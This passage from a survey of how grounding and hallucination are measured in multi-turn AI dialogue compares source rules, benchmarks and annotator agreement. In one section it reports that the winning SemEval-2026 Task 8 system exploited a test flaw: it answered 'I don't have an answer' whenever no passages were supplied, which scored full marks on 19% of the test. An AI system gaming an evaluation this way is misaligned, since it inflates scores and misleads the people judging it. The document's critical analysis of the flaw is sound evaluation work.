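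An assistant can work from a user's premise without asserting it. For example, "If inflation stays at 3%, prices will be about 16% higher in five years" needs only arithmetic to support it. The best argument for rule C is that users set premises, but they can do that without the rule.

### The assistant's own earlier turns

An earlier answer may have had a good source. If an assistant quotes the policy at turn 2 and relies on it again at turn 10, asking for a second citation seems fussy. Users also reasonably hold an assistant to what it has told them. *Scorekeeping* (2018), a philosophical note that builds on Lewis, combines two accounts of assertion, in which the speaker proposes adding information to the common ground and takes on a commitment. Some annotation schemes are close to rule D in practice. In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) told annotators to check factual statements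 against the context, such as retrieved documents and dialogue history, but didn't say whose turns in the history count.

But a commitment obliges the speaker to have support without providing any. Under rule D, an assistant can turn an unsupported claim into a supported one by repeating it. The second "collection is free" passes where the first failed, although nobody has learned anything about collection in between. A system that repeated its errors would score better as the conversation went on.

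A narrower version of rule D avoids this. It counts an earlier assistant turn only if that turn's own support traces back to a document or a user. *VISTA*'s store of verified claims works in a similar way. A policy quoted at turn 2 can still support a claim at turn 10, but the claim about free collection is unsupported.

For most question answering, the most defensible choice is to combine rule B, letting better records override the user, with the narrower version of rule D. Three of the five claims in the warranty reply then have support, and the user should check the other two with the shop. Other purposes justify other rules, so someone testing whether a system keeps to the premises of a story could reasonably use rule C. A score means little unless it is reported with the rule used to produce it.

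### Reported and asserted claims

The user's turn is enough evidence for "You said that students get free batteries" because that is a claim about the conversation, whereas "Students get free batteries" is a claim about the shop.

A strict reading of rule A would reject even the second sentence, because the transcript isn't one of the documents. That seems wrong, since there is no better record of what somebody said. It makes more sense for every rule to accept the transcript as a record of who said what. The four rules then determine whether a statement in the transcript can also support the claim it makes.

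The assistant could then rewrite its reply to pass under any of the rules: "You told me that you bought the laptop in March 2025. If so, the policy covers it until March 2027, but the battery's cover ended in March 2026. You mentioned free batteries for students, but I can't find them in the policy. I also said that collection is free, but I have no source for that." The new reply is longer, but it shows the user which points to confirm.

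Small changes in wording can turn a report of what the user said into an endorsement of it. "You pointed out that students get free batteries" commits the assistant to the claim, and so does "since students get free batteries". Lachenmaier and colleagues used verbs such as "discover" and "find out" in their test questions for this reason. "Did the voters discover that the party is in favour of this?" presupposes that the party is in favour.

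Naming the wrong source also changes the verdict. Under Rule D, "collection is free" would pass because the assistant's earlier turn supports it. "According to the policy, collection is free" would fail, because the policy doesn't contain that claim and the earlier turn doesn't attribute it to the policy.

Reporting what the user said also has limits. An assistant could pass every check by putting "you said" before every claim, but its answers would not be useful. If the user had wrongly claimed that batteries have 24 months' cover, the reply "you said that batteries have 24 months' cover" would be fully supported, but it would leave the user misinformed even though the assistant had the correct figure.

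### Inference, evaluation and advice

The warranty dates follow from the policy by simple arithmetic, but many replies also include statements like "this is a generous warranty" or "you should send it in soon". Tang and colleagues call these "cognitive" statements, in contrast to "factual" ones that restate the context. They judge cognitive statements by a standard based on how courts treat circumstantial evidence. A witness who walked through the rain can say directly that it rained, but if the witness only saw passengers with wet umbrellas, the court can only infer it.

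Annotators first set aside irrelevant statements. They mark each factual statement as "faithful" (supported) or "invented" (unsupported). A cognitive statement faces up to three tests in order, and the annotator stops at the first one it fails:

1. **Rational:** is it plausible, even without direct evidence?
2. **Grounded:** does the context logically support it?
3. **Unequivocal:** is it the only reasonable conclusion, free of subjective judgment?

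| Label | Tests passed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | None | Piccadilly Circus station has a "modern and minimalist aesthetic", from a passage on its construction |
| Speculative | Rational | Life after a long football career can be hard, from a passage on one player's career and arrest |
| Reliable | Rational and Grounded | A highway is an "important" route, from a passage on the towns it serves |
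| Unequivocal | All three | A shop's age limit on entry helps to keep underage customers from its products, which are mostly alcohol |

Tang and colleagues recommend different tests for different uses. A fictional character in a chat app needs to pass only the first test. A general assistant should pass the first two, and systems that give medical, legal or trading decisions should pass all three. In their statistics, they count statements labeled misleading or speculative as unsupported, and statements with either of the other two labels as supported.

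By that standard, 64.8% of the cognitive statements in their human-labelled data were unsupported, against 13.9% of the factual ones. The replies came mainly from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The data are more useful for showing how much the error rate depends on the standard. Of the cognitive statements, 62.2% were speculative and only 2.6% were misleading, so the error rate would fall to 2.6% if statements only had to be plausible. The choice of standard matters more in long conversations, because cognitive statements rose from 15% of the total in the first turns to 50% in the last.

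Sorting statements by one test at a time also helped annotators agree. They agreed on 96.19% of labels this way, compared with 91.51% when they chose among the labels directly, although neither figure is corrected for chance agreement.

Some of the published verdicts are questionable. The annotators called the age-limit statement unequivocal because the policy could only be meant to prevent underage access. But the statement was that the policy helps to prevent it, and a policy can fail in its aim. The line between misleading and speculative is also uncertain. The passage on the station doesn't describe its style, and the passage on the footballer doesn't discuss life after sport. The choice between the two labels depends on how plausible the annotator finds each statement, and that depends on outside knowledge.

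Advice is easier to judge when the checker separates it from the reason behind it. In one of Tang and colleagues' dialogues, a user asks about growing a moringa tree in a cool region, and the assistant recommends protecting it from frost. This advice has a basis because the source passage states that the tree doesn't tolerate frost. In the warranty example, "make any claim on the laptop before March 2027" is grounded if the user's date counts as support, while "Send it in, since collection is free" is grounded only under rule D. A checker must therefore decide separately which sources to admit and how far a reply may reason beyond them.

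### Replies that need no source

Some sentences make no claim that a source could support. *VISTA* labels opinions, recommendations, personal experiences and conversational remarks "out-of-scope", and refusals and admissions of ignorance "abstention". Of the 888 claims its annotators labelled, 227 were out-of-scope and 22 were abstentions. The unsupported rate is 25% if only claims that lacked evidence or contradicted it count as unsupported, and 53% if these two groups count too.

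An acknowledgement needs no source if it only shows understanding. If the user says that students get free batteries, "got it" needs no source, but "yes, that's right" does, because it asserts the claim. Answering "yes" to "Is collection free?" also asserts a claim, that collection is free.

Opinions need no source when they express only the speaker's taste. *VISTA* includes examples in this category that go beyond taste. Its prompt treats the claim that most people prefer front-loading washing machines because they look more modern as a personal preference, but a survey could test this, so it's better treated as a factual claim without evidence. Another example is a speaker's claim to have seen the Mona Lisa. It's reasonable to take a person's word for that, but an AI assistant that claims to have visited the Louvre is saying something false about itself.

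The statement "I don't know what collection costs" needs no source, but "The policy doesn't mention the cost of collection" does, and checking it means reading the whole policy. An admission of ignorance can also presuppose a claim that needs a source. In another of *VISTA*'s examples, a speaker says "I didn't know that RDJ was in that movie", about Robert Downey Jr. and "Iron Man". The speaker's ignorance needs no evidence, but the presupposed claim that Downey was in the film needs a source.

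## What do the dialogue datasets contain, and what do they leave out?

Researchers test dialogue systems and automatic checkers on datasets of conversations in which annotators have marked which replies are supported. Dataset builders have to tell annotators what to check replies against, so every dataset relies on some rule about which sources count, though the rule is often unstated. Most use rule A, under which only documents count.

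### Human replies

The best-known early dataset is Wizard of Wikipedia, from 2019. Two crowd workers talk in English about a topic. The "Apprentice" wants to learn about it and sees no documents. The "Wizard" sees passages from Wikipedia before each reply and picks the sentence that the reply will draw on, or indicates that it will use none. CMU-DoG, which is about films, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects, have a similar design but longer evidence, averaging 215 words in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia.

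Developers trained models to imitate the Wizards, which makes sense only if the Wizards' replies reflect the sentences they picked. Rashkin and colleagues sampled 200 of these replies, choosing only those that followed a turn with a question mark to avoid small talk. Annotators flagged 4% as unusable. The chosen sentence fully supported only 15.6% of the rest, or about 30 replies. In one conversation, the Apprentice asks whether the Wizard has ever been to Kentucky. The Wizard answers that their parents are from there and they have visited a few times, but the evidence gives only the state's official name and location.

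The Wizards' instructions allowed this. They were asked to be engaging as well as informative, and could use the documents as much or as little as they liked. When the same annotators checked human reference answers from QReCC, a dataset of question-and-answer conversations, they found that 87.8% were supported. One unsupported answer gave 1945 as the year of the musical "Carousel", which the passage mentions without a date. The 15.6% therefore reflects the instructions for one dataset more than how people use documents in general.

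In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) audited all of Wizard of Wikipedia and found support for 20.9% of the Wizards' replies. They also give a breakdown from an earlier, smaller sample of all three datasets.

| Human replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported, but unhelpful in the conversation | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
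| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

In Wizard of Wikipedia, a typical reply from the Wizard mixes a fact from the evidence with a personal remark, whereas most replies in CMU-DoG take nothing from the evidence. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues suggest that this is because people find longer texts harder to search and understand. That's plausible, but the three datasets also differ in subject and instructions, which could explain some of the difference.

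The effect on models trained on these replies is less clear. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, 39.8% of replies from a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia were supported, a higher share than for the people it learned from. A version trained to stay close to the evidence reached 92.4%. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues cite the opposite result for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which amplified the unsupported content by around 20%.

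To repair the data, ten crowd workers edited 84.7% of the Wizards' replies. They also edited 28.1% of the other speakers' turns so that the conversations still made sense. The workers rewrote generic and unhelpful replies too, which partly explains why they changed more replies than lacked support. The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 dialogues and about 50,000 turns. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% had support.

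FaithDial counts a reply as supported only if some part of the evidence entails it. The definition mentions the dialogue history, but the history can't supply support. The edited reply in the paper's main example doesn't meet this standard. A user who is terrified of sharks asks whether the Wizard surfs, and the original Wizard claims to love it. The edited Wizard says that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, adds that it is sorry to hear about the user's fear, and then paraphrases a definition of surfing from the evidence. This reply is clearly better than the original, but the evidence doesn't mention bots or the user's fear, which comes from the user's turn.

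### Model replies

The final version of BEGIN, the dataset with the reply about Pokémon and Ringo Starr, contains 12,288 replies written by four models trained on the three datasets above. Annotators saw only the evidence, the reply and the turn just before it, so they could not work out that "he" was someone named three turns earlier, or give credit for a fact the user had supplied at the start. They were also instructed to treat personal stories and opinions as unsupported.

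Descriptions of BEGIN differ because there are two versions. The first, released with *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), contains 8,113 replies from two models, both trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia. It has five labels: "entailment" (supported), "generic", and three for unsupported replies, "hallucination", "off-topic" and "contradiction". The final version keeps "generic" but has a single label for all unsupported replies. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023), which introduces the FADE dataset, cites BEGIN under its first title. FaithDial uses the words "entailment" and "hallucination" but subdivides them differently from both versions. Two papers that report a score "on BEGIN" may therefore have used different replies and labels, and the quickest way to tell is to check the number of replies.

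In the older labels, contradictions made up only 0.6% of the development set, or about five examples, since that set holds a tenth of the data. The models of the time seldom contradicted the evidence and much more often added information that wasn't in it. A checker could miss every contradiction in such a set and its score would barely change.

The 22,245 claims in *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) are possible next turns in Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, and they include deliberate contradictions. Programs generated 10,852 of the claims by negating a sentence, swapping a name or an adjective, filling in blanked-out words, or having a dialogue model reply from the wrong evidence. The researchers kept only the generated claims that existing checkers had most trouble classifying. Crowd workers wrote the other 11,393 to fit a verdict chosen in advance, and were told to avoid words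 like "not" in claims that the evidence should refute. Annotators saw the earlier dialogue and a set of Wikipedia sentences, and could search Wikipedia for more.

The evidence refutes 33% of the claims in DialFact. The researchers chose this proportion, so the dataset can be used to test whether a checker recognizes contradictions, but not to estimate how often systems produce them.

Personal remarks get the same verdict as factual claims that the evidence doesn't settle, "not enough information". If a user mentions family in Ireland and asks "Have you ever been there?", the reply "I haven't been but want to!" automatically gets this verdict. The factual claim "I heard it's the most popular tourist location in Europe!" gets it too. About 41% of the claims with this verdict are personal, so a checker could do fairly well on this verdict by learning to recognize personal remarks.

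### Longer documents and changing evidence

In all these datasets the evidence is short, and in most of them someone has already selected it. *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs* (Golany, Galgani and colleagues, 2024) uses whole meeting transcripts instead. Its dataset, MISeD, has 432 dialogues about 225 meetings, with 4,161 question-answer pairs. Google's Gemini Pro generated both sides of the dialogues, using templates for different kinds of question. Annotators removed 6% of the questions, corrected 11% of the remaining answers and marked the transcript passages that supported each answer. Typically, two passages support an answer, each about 96 words long and separated by about 350 words.

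The model sees the whole dialogue history, but support for its answers has to come from the transcript. Only 13% of the questions depend on earlier turns, which reduces the effect of this limitation. One example is "What other topics did the participants discuss?" The transcript can support each topic in the answer, but only the history shows whether the topic had already come up in the dialogue.

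Golany and colleagues set aside 20% of the responses before judging models' citations by hand, because those responses needed no source. In the dataset itself, the transcript can't answer 31% of the questions, and most answers without marked stretches belong to these questions. But a claim that the transcript doesn't mention something still needs checking, as with the warranty policy.

MISeD is also useful as training data. Without training on it, Gemini Pro's citations fully supported only 20% of the sentences in its responses, mostly because it often gave no citations. Training raised the share to 68%. Gemini Pro was a 2023 model, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

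In Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues' *MTRAG* (2025), the evidence changes as the conversation goes on. The name is short for multi-turn retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model. Annotators talked to a live system of this kind. At each turn they wrote a question, corrected the set of retrieved passages and, on 92% of turns, repaired the system's answer. The 110 conversations average 7.7 turns and draw on Wikipedia, posts from a financial forum, government web pages and technical documentation. Each turn, with everything before it, is a separate task, for a total of 842.

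Generated dialogues cost less to produce, but they seem to be easier for models. An average MTRAG conversation draws on 16.9 different passages, while the conversations that Katsis and colleagues had a program generate from the same documents drew on only 4.6. Models got higher faithfulness scores on the generated conversations. Golany and colleagues similarly found that every model they tested gave worse answers to questions that people had written freely than to those in MISeD.

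MTRAG's rule for support is looser than most. Annotators had to make each answer faithful to "the passages or earlier turns", whether those turns were the user's or the assistant's, which is close to rule D. The models under test had stricter instructions. They had to ground the response in the provided documents, and to say that they had no specific information if the documents didn't contain the answer. If the answer appeared only in something the user had said earlier, an annotator could use it, but a model that followed its prompt would have to decline. Katsis and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

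### How MTRAG scores a response

Three scores between 0 and 1 go into the overall result:

- F, from an LLM judge that looks for support in the passages;
- J, from several LLM judges that compare the response with the human reference answer and the passages;
- A, from formulas that measure how far the response overlaps with the reference answer and the passages.

If the documents don't contain an answer, all three scores are 1 when the response admits this and 0 when it doesn't. If they do contain an answer, a response that claims not to know scores 0. IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the organizers' page for a later competition, ranks systems by the harmonic mean,

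H = 3 / (1/F + 1/J + 1/A),

which stays low if any one of the scores is low. With the annotators' passages supplied, GPT-4o scored 0.69, 0.73 and 0.46, which gives an H of 0.60. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, also got 0.60, and the human reference answers got 0.89.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.89 exaggerates the human advantage. J and A compare each response with the reference answer, so the reference answer is scored against itself. On F, which doesn't use the reference, the gap is between 0.69 and 0.86. When people rated faithfulness from 1 to 4 on a smaller set of answerable questions, the reference answers averaged 3.8 and GPT-4o 3.5.

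These repaired human answers had an F of 0.86 when they were checked against the passages the annotators selected. With the passages the search program found, the same answers' F fell to 0.67, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.65. A low support score can therefore mean that the checker had the wrong passages.

### First questions and later ones

In MTRAG, relevant passages are much harder to find for later questions in a conversation. The best of three search programs put 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for first questions but only 47% for later ones, even after a language model had rewritten each question to stand alone.

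Pronouns and other references to earlier turns explain little of the difference. The program found 48% of the relevant passages for later questions that could be understood on their own, and 42% for those that couldn't. Part of the drop may come from how annotators made the conversations. They started from seed questions, which came from existing question-answering datasets or from documents the researchers had chosen, so a first question was likely to have a clear answer in the collection. For later turns, they were instructed to vary the questions and the passages. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the conversation itself.

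Search isn't the whole problem, though. Given the right passages, almost all of the nine models still answered first questions better than later ones.

Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, built a second benchmark out of the difficult cases. It has 666 tasks, each from a different conversation, and adds documents from banks and telecoms companies. Only 8% of the tasks are first turns. The benchmark concentrates on four situations:

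- the documents don't contain the answer;
- the question is too vague to have a single answer;
- the question makes sense only with the earlier turns;
- the user didn't understand the previous answer, or disagrees with it.

Nearly 46% of the questions that have at least a partial answer depend on earlier turns, compared with about 18% in MTRAG. Rewriting these dependent questions raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 39% to 52%, while rewriting standalone questions raised it from 40% to 46%.

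OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best at writing answers. Given the right passages, it scored 0.65, 0.76 and 0.46 on F, J and A, against 0.85, 0.96 and 0.89 for the human reference answers. It and DeepSeek-V3 also did fairly well on unanswerable questions, because they often gave "I don't know" responses. All the models did badly on vague questions, because they tended to assume one reading and answer it. A separate LLM judge scores responses to vague questions by whether they ask the user for the missing detail. "I can't answer because I don't have your location" fails because it doesn't ask for the location. All the models tested were open, and most were from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

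### The 2026 competition

SemEval, a yearly series of language processing competitions, used MTRAG as training data for its Task 8 in 2026. In subtask A, systems only search for passages. In subtask B, they receive the right passages and write an answer, and in subtask C, they do both the searching and the answering.

Task A is measured by nDCG@5, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of a system's first five results. The system in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) scored 0.5453 and placed third of 38 teams, while the best baseline scored 0.4795. The paper's system scored 0.5312 on Task C.

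*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won Task B against 25 other teams. Seven language models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini selected the one it rated most faithful to the passages. The entry scored 0.7827 on the harmonic mean, compared with 0.6390 for the strongest baseline, gpt-oss-120b.

The winners also found a serious flaw in the test. Of its 507 questions, 97 were unanswerable, and all 97 came with no passages. A program could get full marks on 19% of the test by checking whether any passages were supplied. The winning system did this, replying "I don't have an answer" when there were none. In real use, a search nearly always returns something, so the system has to detect when the passages don't answer the question.

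Bondarenko and colleagues reject the idea that this shortcut explains most of their success, noting that their combined system also beat their best single model on answerable questions, though only by 0.785 to 0.782. On vague questions the single model led by 0.381 to 0.367, because the judge sometimes preferred a confident answer to a request for clarification. Much of the combined system's lead over its best member therefore probably came from the unanswerable questions. Its lead over the baseline is harder to break down, since the paper doesn't give the baseline's score on answerable questions alone.

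### Facts about the user

None of the datasets so far has a label for claims that rest on what users say about themselves. Rashkin and colleagues saw the effect of this in QReCC. Models often took informative statements from an earlier turn instead of the document, sometimes word for word, and annotators had to mark them as unsupported.

The exception is the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track, or iKAT, part of the TREC evaluations of search systems. Each iKAT conversation comes with a list of statements about the user's background and preferences, which could include the penicillin allergy from the earlier example. *TREC iKAT 2023* (2024) reports that at least two organizers labelled every turn with the statements it draws on, and a third settled disagreements. Systems have to find those statements as well as relevant passages from a large collection of web pages. According to a companion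 paper on the test collection, one entry, a Llama model without special training, put about 70% of the relevant statements in its top three.

*Investigating LLM Variability in Personalized Conversational Information Retrieval* (2025) found that searches based on statements chosen by people retrieved more relevant passages than searches based on all of the statements or none of them, for both the 2023 and 2024 conversations.

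iKAT comes closest to rule B, but it doesn't test whether a claim has support. Its labels record that a statement is relevant to a turn, and a statement can be relevant to an answer without supporting anything in it. The statements also come from a prepared list, so a system never has to decide whether something the user has just said is a fact about themselves, a guess or a mistake. Some entrants kept to rule A when writing answers. The system in *Passage Query Methods for Retrieval and Reranking in Conversational Agents* (2025) gave its language model the relevant statements along with the top three passages, then told it to base the response solely on the passages.

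### Other gaps

BEGIN and MTRAG-UN label one turn per conversation or task, so they can't show whether a system that loses track of a source at one turn recovers at the next. MTRAG and MISeD label every turn, but the history is fixed in advance. When a model answers the fifth question of an MTRAG conversation, annotators have already repaired the four answers before it, so a mistake the model would have made at turn 3 can't mislead it at turn 5. These benchmarks can therefore show that later questions are harder, but not that a model's own errors build up.

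The conversations are also short, usually no more than ten exchanges, so no earlier turns have to be dropped to make room for new ones. BEGIN, FaithDial and DialFact all rely on Wizard of Wikipedia, so they share much of the same casual English conversation about encyclopedia topics. MTRAG-UN is also in English, which Rosenthal and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the small number of annotators.

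| Dataset | Who wrote the dialogues | What has labels | History shown | What may count as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Pairs of crowd workers | The sentence behind each Wizard reply | All of it, to the speakers | The chosen sentence |
| BEGIN, final version | People, with a model's reply at the end | 12,288 replies: supported, unsupported or generic | The previous turn | The evidence passage |
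| FaithDial | Crowd workers, editing Wizard of Wikipedia | About 50,000 turns, with Wizard replies edited for support | All of it | The evidence sentence |
| DialFact | People, with a human or generated claim at the end | 22,245 claims: supported, refuted or not enough information | The earlier dialogue | Wikipedia |
| MISeD | Gemini Pro, with human corrections | Supporting stretches for 4,161 answers | All of it | The meeting transcript |
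| MTRAG | Annotators and a live system | Passages and a reference answer for 842 tasks | All of it | Passages or earlier turns for annotators, passages for models |
| MTRAG-UN | Annotators and a live system, with some vague questions added | Passages, a reference answer and the type of difficulty for 666 tasks | All of it | Passages, for models |
| SemEval-2026 Task B | Same method as MTRAG | Reference answers for 507 questions | All of it | The supplied passages |
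| TREC iKAT | The track's organizers | Relevant user statements and passages for each turn | All of it | Web passages and listed facts about the user |

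## Why do annotators disagree about what is supported?

In Rashkin and colleagues' study, two annotators who checked the same QReCC answer against the same document disagreed about 11% of the time. The nine annotators did this work full-time and had practised in a pilot round, where they had to write out the reason for every verdict. Five of them judged each answer, and their agreement about support, corrected for chance, was an alpha of 0.76. For replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, it was 0.79.

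Rashkin and colleagues call this agreement moderate to high. How impressive such a figure is depends on what the annotators had to decide and which cases the researchers counted.

### What the agreement figures leave out

Percentage agreement can be high because one answer is much more common than the other. Before they saw the source, the same annotators said whether they could understand each reply. Pairs of annotators agreed 96% of the time for QReCC and 93% for Wizard of Wikipedia, but the alphas were 0.91 and 0.60. Nearly all the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were understandable, so two annotators who usually answered "yes" would agree most of the time by chance. Some of the QReCC models gave unclear replies more than half the time, which made chance agreement much less likely.

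Katsis and colleagues report 89.6% agreement on faithfulness for MTRAG, not corrected for chance. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 4. They counted as agreeing if all three gave the same score, or if two did and the third was one point away. Annotators picking scores at random would meet this rule about a third of the time, and any mixture of 3s and 4s meets it. Average ratings for the human answers and the two models were between 3.5 and 3.8, so most scores were probably 3s and 4s. The annotators could therefore have disagreed often about whether an answer was fully faithful and still reached nearly 90% agreement.

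For BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues had three annotators label each reply as "fully attributable", "not attributable" or "generic", and got an alpha of 0.7. If all three chose different labels, there was no majority, so the researchers dropped the reply. This removed the worst disagreements from the dataset. The effect on alpha depends on how many replies they dropped and whether they calculated alpha before or after dropping them.

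Suppose the alpha of 0.7 excludes replies that all three annotators labelled differently. The final labels are about 70% "not attributable", 23.5% "fully attributable" and 6.4% "generic". Two annotators labelling at random in those proportions would disagree about 45% of the time, so an alpha of 0.7 means that real pairs disagreed about 13.5% of the time. Every pair disagrees in a three-way split, so if such splits had made up 3% of the replies, including them would lower alpha to about 0.65.

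BEGIN's labels also hide some disagreement. In a pilot, Dziri and colleagues tried to use separate labels for replies that add unsupported information, contradict the evidence, or are off-topic. These categories were hard to define and annotate, so the final version labels all such replies "not attributable". Two annotators now count as agreeing even if one thinks a reply contradicts the evidence and the other thinks it is off-topic. The 0.7 agreement is evidence that people can usually tell whether a reply has support, but not that they can tell what is wrong with it. The annotators also had no label for unclear replies, so they had to guess what those replies meant.

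When replies are split into claims, annotators can also disagree about which claims a reply makes. For *VISTA*, a language model drafted a list of claims for each reply, and three linguistics undergraduates could add, edit or delete claims before labelling them. Their alpha was 0.832, but it covers only claims that matched across annotators, either word for word or by a close similarity score. It therefore leaves out cases where one annotator noticed a presupposition and another missed it. On average, 75% of the claims listed by at least one of two annotators were listed by both. All three annotators started from the same draft, which must have made their lists more alike.

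The highest recent agreement figures come from a task that leaves annotators less to interpret. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators followed a predefined protocol to compare the responses of 17 models with verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

| Study | Annotators per item | What they judged | Agreement | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
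| Rashkin and colleagues, QReCC | 5 | Whether the document supports the whole reply | alpha 0.76 | Replies that annotators flagged or couldn't understand |
| Rashkin and colleagues, Wizard of Wikipedia | 5 | The same | alpha 0.79 | The same |
| Dziri and colleagues, BEGIN | 3 | Supported, unsupported or generic | alpha 0.7 | Why a reply is unsupported, and possibly three-way splits |
| *VISTA* | 3 | Which of five labels fits each claim | alpha 0.832 | Claims that didn't match across annotators |
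| Katsis and colleagues, MTRAG | 3 | Faithfulness from 1 to 4 | 89.6% | Many one-point differences, and chance |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | 2 | Responses against verified answers | kappa 0.94 to 0.98 | Questions without a verified answer |

### Annotators and experts

Annotators can agree with one another because they share a habit. To check for this in the AIS study, two of the researchers labelled 50 QReCC answers separately, then discussed them until they reached a consensus, with the option of marking a case as "either option acceptable". The annotators' alpha against this consensus was 0.54, well below the 0.76 among themselves. Fifty answers are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the researchers were usually stricter than the annotators.

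Most of the disagreements about support in QReCC involved names. In the John Adams conversation described earlier, the annotators passed the reply, but the experts rejected it because the matching sentence in the document calls him only "adams". To pass the reply, a reader has to connect that surname with John Adams. A portrait caption just before the sentence makes this easier by giving his full name, although another caption names Abigail Smith Adams. A reader who already knows that John Adams was a lawyer may make the connection without noticing.

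The other example in the paper is about a charity founded by the musician John Mayer. He appears only as "mayer" in the key sentence, but the next sentence refers to the charity auctioning "john mayer items". In both cases the passage contains enough to identify the person, so the annotators' verdict seems at least as reasonable as the experts'. The experts had the advantage of discussion and familiarity with the definitions, but not necessarily more practice at the task, and their consensus isn't definitive.

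The argument over the surname distracts from the more serious problem that the reply doesn't correct the user's premise about Harvard, which came from the system's own earlier answer. Annotators can disagree about this reply without misreading it. It should pass if they check only its sentence, but fail if they ask whether the exchange leaves the user with an accurate picture. Annotators stopped writing out their reasons after the pilot, so the data wouldn't show whether a "no" was because of the premise or the surname.

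The annotators weren't consistently lenient about names either. In another conversation, a reply says that Ann Veneman received an award from a Californian university, while the document says that "she" received it and mentions "veneman" elsewhere. Three of the five annotators rejected the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to settle such questions in the instructions, including whether a surname is enough to identify someone and whether a place name needs a qualification.

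The gap was wider for summaries of news articles, where annotators and experts had to decide whether a summary made sense on its own. Agreement between the two groups was no better than chance (alpha = −0.04). One summary that the annotators accepted and the experts rejected begins "in fact, it's an advert", with no earlier mention of what "it" is.

### Relabelling 227 turns

*VISTA*'s annotators labelled 227 turns, all from existing datasets, so their verdicts can be compared with the datasets' original ones. In this comparison, a turn counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported.

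| Original label | New verdict: supported | New verdict: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 52 | 82 |
| Unsupported | 8 | 137 | 145 |

The old and new verdicts differ for 60 turns, or 26.4%. Nearly all the changes are from "supported" to "unsupported". The new annotators upheld 137 of the 145 "unsupported" labels but only 30 of the 82 "supported" ones. Chance-corrected agreement between the old and new labels is low (a kappa of about 0.35), although the new annotators agreed well with one another.

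The paper's first author sorted the 60 turns by hand:

- 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims that the original annotators had missed;
- 18 consisted mainly of opinions or expressions of uncertainty that the original datasets had marked as supported;
- 6 had support once the annotator took the earlier conversation into account;
- 2 contained disfluent text, which may have affected the labels.

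*VISTA* classes both the 34 and the 18 as errors in the original labels. This is convincing for the 34, assuming the author sorted them correctly. The 18 are harder to call errors, because they depend on how a dataset should treat a sentence that needs no source. *VISTA* argues that an opinion isn't a factual error, and counts opinions as unsupported here only to match the older benchmarks. Counting only the 34, the rate of missed errors is 15% of turns.

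Even that figure doesn't apply to the datasets as a whole, because the researchers chose 40 of the 140 conversations based on a program's prediction that they contained an abstention or a contradiction. They also warn that the new instructions may themselves have produced stricter labels. An annotator who has to check each of about four claims per turn will look harder than one who gives a single verdict, and has four chances to find a fault. The study can't separate the effect of better reading from the effect of a stricter task. Having the same people label the same turns both ways would help separate them.

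### Errors and charitable readings

These disagreements have four main causes: plain error, charitable reading, ambiguous language, and different rules about which sources count.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Rashkin and colleagues' instructions include a reply saying that six basketball players have each won an award four times. According to the source, two of them have won it four times and the other four have won it three times. An annotator who marks this reply as supported has misread something or stopped reading too early.

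Practice and feedback seem to reduce such errors. A project lead checked samples of the annotators' work on summaries and judged 67% correct in the first batch, then 87%, 94% and 100% in later batches. The 67% comes from only about five annotations, though, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Adding annotators also helps if they make different mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collected up to six labels for each answer in a dataset where the evidence can run to 94,000 characters. Annotators are tempted to skim evidence that long, and if they all miss the same sentence, the majority label will be wrong. Chen and colleagues also found that programs for detecting unsupported claims did significantly worse when the errors in their training labels depended on the example, as human errors do, rather than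 being random.

Charitable reading comes from a skill that people need in conversation, not from carelessness. Listeners routinely fill in what a speaker leaves unclear, and annotators do the same for a program. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during the first stage to limit this, but their annotators still filled in missing names and referents.

Instructions can make annotators less charitable. Under the AIS guidelines, for example, annotators should reject a reply saying that the New York subway opened "in late 1904" when the source gives only "1904". Training people on cases like this should make their verdicts more alike, but it doesn't show that the chosen level of strictness is right. A rule that always required a full name would remove the disagreement over John Adams, but annotators would then have to reject a reply that most readers would consider well supported.

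### Ambiguous language

Some sentences have two reasonable readings, and the source supports only one of them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives the example of a summary saying that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. The annotators kept both verdicts and labelled the sentence "ambiguous".

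Annotators used that label for fewer than 1% of 2,044 sentences. Conversations probably contain more such cases than summaries, because replies are full of pronouns and fragments.

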